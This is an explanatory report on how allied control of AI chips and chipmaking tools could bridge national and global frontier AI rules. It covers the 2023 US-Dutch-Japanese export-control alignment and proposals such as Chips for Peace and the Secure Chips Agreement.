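# Allied control of chip supply as a middle path between national and global AI rules

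## What the question is, and how AI chips get made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A frontier AI restriction is a legal limit on developing or deploying these systems, such as a ban on training them without government approval. Any country with AI developers can pass one, but its law mostly applies only within its borders. The people, money and customers behind frontier AI can cross those borders, so the restricted work may move to another country.

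A rule that binds every country would close that gap, but governments may never agree on one, so there is interest in an arrangement between national and global rules. A few allied states control the machines and chips that frontier AI needs, and they could refuse both to countries that will not accept the same limits. Judging this idea requires knowing what escapes regulation when one country acts alone, and who makes AI chips.

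### What leakage means

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which proposes such an alliance led by the United States, gives two reasons why one country's rules may fall short. Other governments may loosen their laws to attract capital and talent, and they may want to build AI systems of their own. Writers on the subject tend to call both of these leakage, though they are different.

In a relocation, a developer moves its training runs to a country without the limit. Its staff may not have to move, since engineers can run a foreign data centre over the internet. In a catch-up, the developer stays and complies while a foreign rival gains on it, perhaps with the investors and researchers that the developer has lost. A developer that relocates needs a host country with large data centres, and most countries fill theirs with imported chips, so the exporting states can stop the move by refusing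 to sell. Refusing to sell chips would not stop a rival in a country that makes its own. Against that rival, the allies would have to cut off chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip.

Leakage has a simple formula:

leakage = increase in the activity outside ÷ reduction in the activity inside

If a restriction cuts training inside a country by 100 units of computing power, and training elsewhere rises by 30 units as a result, leakage is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, and the world total falls by 70 units. At 100% leakage the restriction moves training elsewhere without reducing the total, and above 100% it increases the total. Climate economists use the same ratio for carbon taxes, to measure how much of one country's lost steel or cement production moves to another country.

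The words "as a result" make leakage hard to measure. A model that a Chinese company would have trained anyway is not leakage, even if it worries the government that restricted its own companies. An analyst has to estimate what foreign developers would have done without the restriction, which nobody can observe.

The ratio also weights every unit of computing power equally. Suppose one frontier training run takes 10 units. Leakage of 10% could then be a single frontier run, which may be what the law was meant to prevent, while leakage of 60% spread over hundreds of small runs might do little harm. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that a restriction has worked.

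Computing power, or compute, is still the usual thing to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons: training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them; sellers can withhold advanced chips; and engineers can count a run's operations. Data and algorithms are much harder to see, withhold or count. This argument assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable systems, which some researchers dispute.

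### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for training or running large AI models. Nvidia's H100, a common one, has 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. No single company or country makes such a chip from start to finish.

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. Nvidia, an American company, leads in design, and O'Keefe called its chips the "gold standard" for large models. Its American competitors include AMD. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading designer in China. Most of these companies own no chip factory. They design the circuits with specialised software, mostly from American suppliers, and send the finished layout to a contract manufacturer, called a foundry.

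The foundry needs tools. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, lead in machines that deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, also sells etching and deposition machines, and dominates the market for equipment that coats silicon discs, or wafers, with light-sensitive chemicals. The location of these companies explains why the United States turned to the Netherlands and Japan when it sought to align export controls in 2023.

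Fabrication is the most concentrated step. Taiwan's TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint reported in Lahiri (2026), *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. That revenue includes sales of chips for phones, cars and household goods, so the figure probably understates TSMC's share of AI chip fabrication. O'Keefe put its share of advanced AI chips at 90% in 2024, with Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States as the only major competitors.

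China's foundries are growing, but more slowly than the market. The three largest had about 8.5% of the market's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 9.7% in 2022, according to figures from another research firm, TrendForce, in the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Because these are shares of revenue, a boom in AI pushes the Chinese share down even when Chinese output rises, since TSMC charges far more for a wafer of AI processors than a Chinese foundry can for a wafer of older chips.

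An AI processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) that sits right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, by the estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The sum exceeds 100% because of rounding.) Samsung gained 12 points that quarter, while SK hynix lost 8 and Micron 3, so shares can shift quickly. A Chinese company, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), does have a share of the overall DRAM market, with 9% in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

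| Market | Largest suppliers outside China, by share of revenue | Largest Chinese supplier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries, Q3 2026 | TSMC 75%, Samsung about 6.4% | SMIC, about 5% | Lahiri |
| High-bandwidth memory, Q2 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | None large enough to register | EconoTimes |
| All DRAM, Q3 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% | CXMT, 9% | The Korea Times |

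Packaging joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), technicians mount both on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC also leads in packaging, ahead of specialists such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. A shortage of packaging can hold up chip production. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for packaging and for the newest production lines still exceeded supply, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026).

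The finished chips go into data centres by the tens of thousands. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, all American, were the largest operators when O'Keefe wrote. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing power, which weakens any control on chip sales because a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country.

According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the AI supply chain's total value. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each of the goods that nuclear exporting states jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Such steps are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that the governments with jurisdiction over those suppliers can cut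 others off.

But different governments control different chokepoints. The United States has the designers and much of the tool industry, but not the leading foundry or the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory. That is changing a little, as TSMC already makes Nvidia chips at its plant in Arizona, part of a $265 billion commitment to the United States, Lahiri reports. For now, a club would need Taiwan and South Korea to withhold finished AI chips, but could start with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan if it wanted to withhold only the tools.

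### Printing with light

The argument over tool controls is largely about which lithography machines China should be allowed to have. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath and add the next layer, and the cycle repeats dozens of times.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers estimate the narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure as

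line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k stands for how well the factory runs the process; 0.3 is close to the practical best. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, with water between lens and wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. That gives 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and, in the standard model, an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 12.

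Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, so the Dutch government decides whether they can be exported, under whatever pressure Washington applies. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon make the best DUV machines, so limiting exports of those also requires the Japanese government's agreement.

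A chipmaker without EUV can still go below 43 nanometres. It splits a dense pattern over several masks, the stencils that hold the image, and exposes the wafer once for each, so that the second set of lines falls into the gaps left by the first. Two exposures roughly halve the spacing and four halve it again. A related method gets the same effect with fewer exposures and more rounds of deposition and etching. TSMC itself made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with DUV alone. (The "7 nanometres" is a label for a generation of chips, and no longer the size of any part of them; a smaller number means a newer and denser chip.)

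Extra passes take time and lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Each one occupies a scarce machine and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass ruins 2% of the chips that still work. If a chip has ten critical layers and each takes one pass, 0.98 to the power of 10, or 82%, survive. If each layer takes four passes, 0.98 to the power of 40, or 45%, survive. Real passes are not all equally risky, and EUV has defects of its own, but extra passes do lower the yield.

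A ban on EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips more expensive and scarcer, but not impossible to make. Huawei showed this in 2023 with a 7-nanometre phone chip. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, calls this a major development in the contest over chips. How many such chips Chinese factories can make, and at what yield, is disputed. A factory that uses repeated exposure also relies more heavily on its DUV machines, so limits on those machines, and on their parts and repairs, hurt it more.

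### Licences, and goods made abroad

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale to a foreign buyer. The seller applies, naming the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Most goods need no licence. The requirement depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. It keeps a list of controlled items, where AI chips have their own entries with performance thresholds. A separate list names foreign organisations to which even ordinary American goods may need a licence. For some items and destinations, officials refuse licences by default, so the requirement works as a ban with possible exceptions.

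Governments normally control goods that leave their own territory, but the United States also controls some goods made abroad. Under its de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under American export law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%, or 10% for destinations under embargo. At the 25% threshold, a European machine that sells for $100 million would be covered if it contained $30 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20 million. For certain chipmaking tools the United States has set the threshold at zero, so one controlled American part is enough.

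The foreign direct product rule goes further because it can cover goods with no American parts. It applies to specified goods that foreign companies make directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip, a Taiwanese foundry makes it, and it contains no American parts. If the foundry uses etching machines from California, the United States can require it to get an American licence before shipping the chip to China. Nearly every advanced foundry uses such machines. Bradford and her co-authors describe the October 2022 controls, which drew on this kind of reach, as covering American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world.

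American officials have little direct power over a factory in Taiwan or the Netherlands, but they can threaten to cut the company off from American tools, parts and software, which few chip companies could do without. The threat weakens as foreign suppliers learn to replace what they buy from America, and it can antagonise the governments whose companies it targets. Washington would rather have allies pass their own controls, partly because a Dutch licence requirement for a Dutch machine causes no dispute over jurisdiction.

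### One state, a club, or everyone

A government that wants to restrict frontier AI has broadly three options. It can act alone, for example by requiring risk assessments or approval before large training runs, and accept any leakage that follows. It can join an allied club, a small group of states that accept common rules and deny non-members chips and the tools to make them. O'Keefe proposes a club whose members would regulate their own developers, share the gains from AI and coordinate export controls against outsiders. The third option is to seek a worldwide agreement that includes China. Belfield sketches an international AI agency for this, modelled on the body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. A club could also grow into a worldwide agreement. Belfield would let any country import advanced chips once the agency had certified its regulation, and O'Keefe leaves open whether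 non-democracies could join.

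## How the United States, the Netherlands and Japan aligned their export controls in 2023

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already form something close to an allied club on chipmaking tools. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began to require export licences for advanced equipment, months after the United States had stopped most sales of its own equipment to China's leading chipmakers. The three governments have never published an agreement, so outsiders have had to infer its terms from each country's rules and from anonymous officials.

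### An EUV licence runs out

The alignment grew out of a dispute over the sale of one machine to China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer, which Nikkei and others identified as SMIC, China's largest foundry. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the American campaign to stop the sale, citing people who knew of it.

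American officials first looked for a legal way to block the sale of the machine to China. The Commerce Department audited the machine under the de minimis rule, but one of Reuters' sources said that its American parts fell short of the 25% threshold. The officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government. Defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the machine.

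ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. What people usually call the Dutch refusal of 2019 was therefore, on paper, a lapsed licence. Rutte received the intelligence report 18 days after the licence expired, so at most it helped persuade his government not to issue another. The Dutch foreign ministry would not discuss the case.

US officials had learned that US law did not cover ASML's most important product, but that the Dutch government could block its export without passing a law or announcing a decision.

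### Washington acts alone

The United States made its next big move without the allies. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and Taiwan's government said publicly that it would support enforcement. The Netherlands and Japan mattered for the controls on chipmaking tools.

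BIS controlled the tools in three ways. It created a new category on its control list, 3B090, for equipment that only makers of advanced chips need, and required a licence to sell it to anyone in China. It also required a licence for any American product, down to ordinary parts, if the seller knew that it would go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Finally, it required American citizens and companies to get a licence to ship or service even wholly foreign tools for such factories. An American engineer therefore needed a licence to repair a Dutch machine there, even if the machine had no American parts.

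The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the thresholds for an advanced factory:

- logic chips, which do the computing, with non-planar transistors (a raised, three-dimensional design) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM memory with a half-pitch, half the spacing between its lines, of 18 nanometres or less
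- flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

An American supplier could keep selling general-purpose tools to SMIC's 28-nanometre plants but needed a licence to sell the same tools to its 14-nanometre plants. Officials would refuse such licences by default for Chinese-owned factories. They would consider applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or listed friendly countries, and they soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies permission for one year.

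The American controls were vulnerable to backfilling, in which a foreign supplier takes the sales that a restricted supplier has given up. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describe the problem in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Dutch and Japanese companies had increasingly stayed out of markets that American companies dominated, because winning even a small, unprofitable share would have required billions of dollars of research. Once the Americans had to leave China, a rival could have had that large market to itself, and the sales might have paid for the research. It could then have used its new products to compete with the Americans everywhere else. The United States would have lost revenue and strengthened its competitors, and China would still have had its chipmaking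 tools.

Allen and Benson estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They don't explain how they reached either figure. A year or two seems short for products that, by their own account, would cost billions to develop, though it is more plausible where a company such as Tokyo Electron already sold something similar. Their argument does not depend on the dates, since American companies would have lost their market for little gain in security even if replacement had been slow.

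The United States also needed the allies because it had no advanced lithography machines of its own to withhold. CSIS calculated that in 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99% of the world market for lithography machines, which project patterns onto wafers.

Allen and Benson give two reasons why the United States imposed controls before its allies did. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of new controls, and the Biden administration wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to accept a burden it was unwilling to accept itself. BIS says it had briefed and consulted close allies beforehand, and it promised in the rule to replace its own controls with multilateral ones if an international regime adopted them.

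### The understanding of January 2023

The talks ended in Washington on 27 January 2023. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that day, citing people familiar with the talks, that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some of its immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. The governments planned no announcement, and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte told reporters that his government would "only communicate in a very limited way" about the subject.

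Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the governments still had details to settle. CSIS's sources confirmed that it included limits on advanced lithography exports to China and a commitment to prevent backfilling. Allen and Benson said they had inferred the rest from American policy and Dutch law. They thought it probably covered components, and possibly expert advice and some materials.

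The rules that followed matched some of their inferences. They expected the allies to draw the line at immersion DUV, and the allies did. They also expected the Dutch government to rely on Article 4 of the European Union's export regulation, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, but the government used Article 9, which concerns public security more broadly. They expected both allies to treat foreign-owned factories in China more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. Neither ally published such a distinction, though officials may apply one when deciding on licences.

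Secrecy had a practical cost. Without a published text, nobody outside the three governments can say whether one of them has broken its word.

### Three sets of rules

The Dutch government announced its plans first, in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), a letter of 8 March from the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, to parliament. She wrote that the new controls would cover the most advanced immersion DUV machines and deposition equipment, and that the government had chosen them with surgical precision. Japan published a draft on 31 March and the final ordinance on 23 May, to take effect on 23 July. The Dutch order came out on 30 June and took effect on 1 September.

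Japan's list has 23 items: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection, according to the trade ministry (METI)'s *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023). The lithography items are immersion DUV machines, equipment that coats and develops wafers for EUV, the protective covers for EUV masks, and the machines that make the covers.

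*半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for security trade controls, compares Japan's draft controls with the American list. A single Japanese deposition item, which includes equipment for plating cobalt, covered about 95% or more of the American category 3B090. The other ten deposition items had no counterpart in that category. The overlap is the best published evidence that Japan kept its agreement on backfilling. The comparison also shows that Japan's list was longer than the American one. The American rule on factories made up for much of the difference, because it could stop the sale of any American tool to an advanced Chinese plant.

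The Dutch list, set out in the government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), is shorter. Its six equipment entries cover lithography machines, protective covers for EUV masks, machines that make the covers, and three kinds of deposition tool. The deposition entries affect ASM International, a company in Almere that is separate from ASML, as the Dutch trade publication Computable noted.

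The order defines the machines by two measurements rather than by ASML model names. The first is the finest line that a machine can print, which must be 45 nanometres or less. Officials calculate it with the line-width formula given earlier, setting k at 0.25. For an immersion machine, this gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, so the order covers it. An older DUV machine without water has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres, above the limit.

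The Dutch government brought a class of immersion machines under control largely by changing k, a constant used to calculate the narrowest line a machine can print. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, had the same 45-nanometre limit but set k at 0.35. With that value, an immersion machine's calculated line width is 50 nanometres, so it needs no licence.

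The second measurement is overlay, or how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. The order covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay matters most for the repeated exposures that chipmakers without EUV rely on. ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i, which has an overlay of 1.4 nanometres, and its later immersion models, but not the NXT:1980i, at 1.6 nanometres, or the older NXT:1970i.

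The three countries' controls also covered different destinations. The American tool controls applied to China, the Dutch order applies to every destination outside the European Union, and Japan's ordinance applies to every country. However, Japanese exporters can get bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, for 42 countries and territories, but need individual licences for about 160 others, including China. The 42 are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Japan and Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore.

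Neither Japan nor the Netherlands imposed a ban. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that officials might approve an export if they saw no risk of military use, according to CISTEC. The Dutch government expected 24 applications at first, then 20 a year, and wanted to know in advance who would use each machine and for what. CSIS points out that the Dutch government could switch from deciding case by case to refusing by default without publishing the change, so its policy may be stricter than its written rules.

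The three countries' controls differed most on servicing, meaning the maintenance, parts and software updates that installed tools need. The American rule restricts what people do, so an American engineer needs a licence to repair a controlled tool in China, whoever made it. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan adopted an equivalent restriction. The Dutch order covers specially designed parts, as well as software and technology for using the machines. Japan's ordinance covers software for using the machines and technology for designing or making them. Neither covers maintenance that requires none of these controlled items.

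| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 October 2022; rule on work by Americans, 12 October | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Tools | 11 listed types, plus any American product for an advanced Chinese factory | 23 listed types | Six listed types |
| Destinations | China | All countries | All countries outside the EU |
| Licence decisions | Refusal by default for Chinese-owned factories | Case by case, by risk of military use | Case by case |
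| Servicing | Americans need a licence, even for foreign tools | No rule on service work; covers software for use | No rule on service work; covers parts, software and technology for use |
| Source | Bureau of Industry and Security, CSIS | METI, CISTEC | Dutch government |

### Why neither ally named China

Few people doubted that the Dutch and Japanese rules were aimed at China. Jiji Press' headline, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), describes Japan as acting "with exports to China in mind". Officially, though, the Dutch government called its measure "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Nishimura told reporters that Japan's measure was not aimed at any particular country and did not follow the American measure. Schreinemacher's letter names Russia, as a state that could block changes to the Wassenaar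 list, but not China.

Japan and the Netherlands most likely avoided naming China in their controls because they feared retaliation. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* gives this explanation, though it is an inference, since no minister would say so in public. Their laws also made neutral wording easy. Dutch export policy is generally country-neutral, and Japan's foreign trade law lets the government restrict exports for the sake of peace and security without naming a destination. Trade law was another reason for neutral wording. China had already complained to the World Trade Organization that the American controls were discriminatory, and that charge is harder to make against a rule that covers all destinations.

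China responded despite the silence, which may have softened its reaction. Its ambassador to the Netherlands told a Dutch newspaper in March 2023 that the controls would "not be without consequences". Its foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his Japanese counterpart that a blockade would only make China more determined to develop its own industry. Days after the Dutch order, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) told clients that these requirements might be related to the Dutch order.

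The neutral wording of the Dutch and Japanese rules also makes it easier for a government to change its policy. The rules do not require officials to refuse a sale to China, so a later government could approve one without changing the law or admitting that its policy had changed.

### Who licenses the older machines

Chinese factories could still use the NXT:1970i and 1980i to make advanced chips through repeated exposures. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap itself by extending its controls to immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres. It set the de minimis threshold for these machines at zero if they were going to an advanced logic factory in China. ASML now needed Washington's permission to ship these older DUV machines from the Netherlands to those factories, although its EUV machine had fallen outside American jurisdiction in 2019.

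The American rule's zero threshold would not apply if the country exporting the machine had put it on its own control list. The Dutch government did so in an order of 2 September 2024 that widened its licence requirement (Dutch government, 2024), and from then on ASML applied to The Hague for licences for these models. The government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) describes the change as another case-by-case licence requirement, not a ban. Chinese buyers still needed a supplier with a licence, but the Dutch government again decided whether to grant one.

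On 8 September 2024, a day after the Dutch change took effect, Japan brought in new thresholds for seven of its 23 listed items, including immersion lithography. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) says the change was meant to provide a level playing field in light of other countries' latest controls. METI had published the change in July, so the dates suggest that the governments were still coordinating, although none of them announced a joint decision.

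BIS went further on 2 December 2024, claiming control over many foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for China, or for named Chinese factories, if their makers had used American technology. But it exempted exports from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. The Dutch government (2025) widened its licence requirement again in January, effective 1 April.

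The clearest benefit of alignment for the Netherlands and Japan was that the United States let them license their own companies' exports. This gave them a reason to keep their controls close to the American ones, but any gap could lead the United States to claim authority over those exports. The allies quarrelled over such gaps again in 2025 and 2026.

### What moved the allies

The public record supports some of the likely motives much better than others.

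All three governments give security as their official reason. The Dutch order's explanatory note says that chips from these machines could contribute to advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The note is weaker evidence of Dutch motives than it seems, because European law allows a national control of this kind only on grounds of public security or human rights, so officials would have had to cite one of these whatever their real reasons. The intelligence report that Rutte received in 2019 is better evidence that security was a factor in the talks, but only Reuters' unnamed sources describe it, and its contents are secret.

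American pressure is the best documented motive, at least for the Netherlands. The evidence includes Reuters' account of 2019 and a remark by Rutte's successor, Dick Schoof, who said in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard". He also described the two countries as aligned on China, so he may not have felt that the pressure forced a policy on an unwilling government. American officials sometimes went directly to ASML, which had licences to ship some advanced DUV machines to China until January 2024. Weeks before that deadline, they asked the company to cancel some of those shipments, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

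The record is thinner for Japan. Jiji reported that Washington had called on Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps, while Nishimura denied that Japan was following the American lead. Both can be true, because a government can choose for itself to do what an ally has asked. Japan's longer list fits that reading, since Japan would have had little reason to add ten deposition items missing from the American category if it only wanted to satisfy Washington.

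Fear of American extraterritorial rules probably mattered, but none of the three governments' published documents from early 2023 confirms it. Reuters had reported in 2019 that the Commerce Department was considering a lower de minimis threshold, so the Dutch government knew that Washington might extend its reach. There is stronger evidence from September 2024, when the Dutch government took over licensing for the same machines that Washington had claimed authority over, but the reason it gave was the Netherlands' own security.

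Commercial interests gave the Dutch and Japanese governments reasons both to resist and to support controls. Selling more to China would have benefited their toolmakers in the short run, and ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned two days before the talks ended that China would eventually develop the technology itself. But the controls cost the companies little at first. ASML did not expect them to affect its 2023 revenue forecast, and Japanese companies had told Nishimura that the effect would be limited. Schreinemacher's letter also lists "the preservation of Dutch technological leadership" among the aims of export policy, next to preventing military use and unwanted strategic dependence. A government that wanted to protect its toolmakers could thus support narrow controls, especially if American competitors faced the same ones, but would have found broad controls much harder to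 accept.

### No limit on AI development

The understanding covered chipmaking equipment, and none of the rules that followed limits how anyone trains or deploys AI models in the United States, the Netherlands or Japan. A toolmaker in California now needed a licence to sell an etching machine to SMIC's most advanced factories, but an AI company in the same state could still train a model of any size.

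In the American rule, BIS cited Chinese use of AI in military decision-making and in surveillance of citizens as a reason to deny China chips. The Dutch order and METI's summary of the Japanese ordinance focus on the military use of chips and do not mention AI. Schreinemacher did not mention it in her letter either.

In O'Keefe's proposal, members of the club would regulate their own AI developers. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan accepted no such duty in 2023, and they set no AI rule that an outsider could adopt to regain access to chipmaking tools. Their officials ask who will use a machine and for what purpose, which they could not have learned from even a strict Chinese law on frontier AI.

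## The case for an allied club

The 2023 understanding gave three governments a way to cut off the supply of tools to a country's chip factories, but they attached no AI rule to it. Advocates of an allied club want to add one that would allow only states that limit frontier AI at home to buy advanced chips. Developers would then have fewer places to relocate to, and governments with lax rules would have a reason to tighten them.

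Three proposals describe how this could work. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international body to certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement followed in 2024.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Jurisdictional certification |
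|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and its democratic allies, then most states willing to accept the terms | The allies that make chips and tools, then any state that passes inspection | Any state whose regulation meets the standard |
| What members must do | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, deny chips to states that undercut the rules | Apply common safeguards, track AI chips, refuse large sales to uncertified states | Hold developers to minimum standards and restrict trade with uncertified states |
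| What outsiders lose | Advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing, the most capable models | Large quantities of the newest AI chips | Markets for goods made with AI, and possibly AI hardware |
| How cheating comes to light | Expert inspections, reviews by other members, intelligence | A chip registry, random audits, remote checks, data-centre visits | Audits of each state's regulatory system |

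### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, took the name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech at the United Nations. The United States had a large lead in nuclear technology, and Eisenhower used it to promise help with peaceful uses while trying to limit the dangers. O'Keefe thinks the American lead in AI offers a similar opportunity.

The domestic rules would be narrow. Developers would test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before release, such as help with engineering a pathogen. Common rules would determine whether and how developers could release models with these capabilities, and each state could treat other models as it liked. Officials would find the developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing, so most AI businesses would never deal with the regulator. O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open because nobody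 yet knows how to solve all the safety problems.

States that gain most from frontier AI would also owe something to the other members, especially those in the Global South. O'Keefe mentions cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash, and he wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what would attract them. The form of these benefits matters because a state could collect its share and then leave the club. It would keep any chips or copy of a model it had received, but the club could end its access to a model running in another member's data centre the day it left.

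The third commitment is to keep high-risk AI out of non-members' hands. Members would protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They would widen today's export controls to cover large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe compares this part of the plan to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. He expects the allies to want formal procedures that check the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest members.

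The three commitments support each other. Benefit-sharing compensates poorer members for the cost of regulating, and denial keeps outsiders from undercutting members. O'Keefe doubts that governments would trust a world regulator to oversee AI companies directly, so a central organisation would write standards and members would put them into national law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review each other, as governments already do in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The most powerful members would add their own intelligence and law enforcement. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

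Expulsion would be a serious threat even to a state that controls an essential part of the supply chain. Taiwan's foundries need Dutch lithography machines and American etching tools, and ASML depends on American parts. Members could hurt one another by withholding supplies, so each has a reason to keep the rules.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield splits the work between two institutions. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write safeguards for frontier AI and check that states applied them. The Secure Chips Agreement would impose a trade penalty on states that the agency found had not.

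Belfield takes this link from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III forbids its parties to supply nuclear material, or the equipment to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement would apply a similar rule to AI chips. Members could not export large quantities of the newest chips to a state that the agency had not found compliant, but a state that came into compliance later could buy again. Belfield thinks the comparison works because enriching uranium and training a frontier model both depend on an input that is hard to make. He argues that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively.

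He would build it in four phases, beginning with a registry. Every advanced AI chip would get a unique identity, and companies would report each transfer of the chip from the time it left the factory until it was destroyed. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.

Next, the registry would become a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip turned up where it should not be, its last recorded holder would have to answer for it. Inspectors would audit at random, which Belfield thinks is probably enough because a frontier data centre needs so many chips. For example, if a company had secretly sold 5% of its registered chips and an inspector asked to see 60 of them at random, the chance of picking none of the missing chips would be under 5% (0.95 to the power of 60). But audits only work for chips that the registry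 lists and at sites that inspectors can enter.

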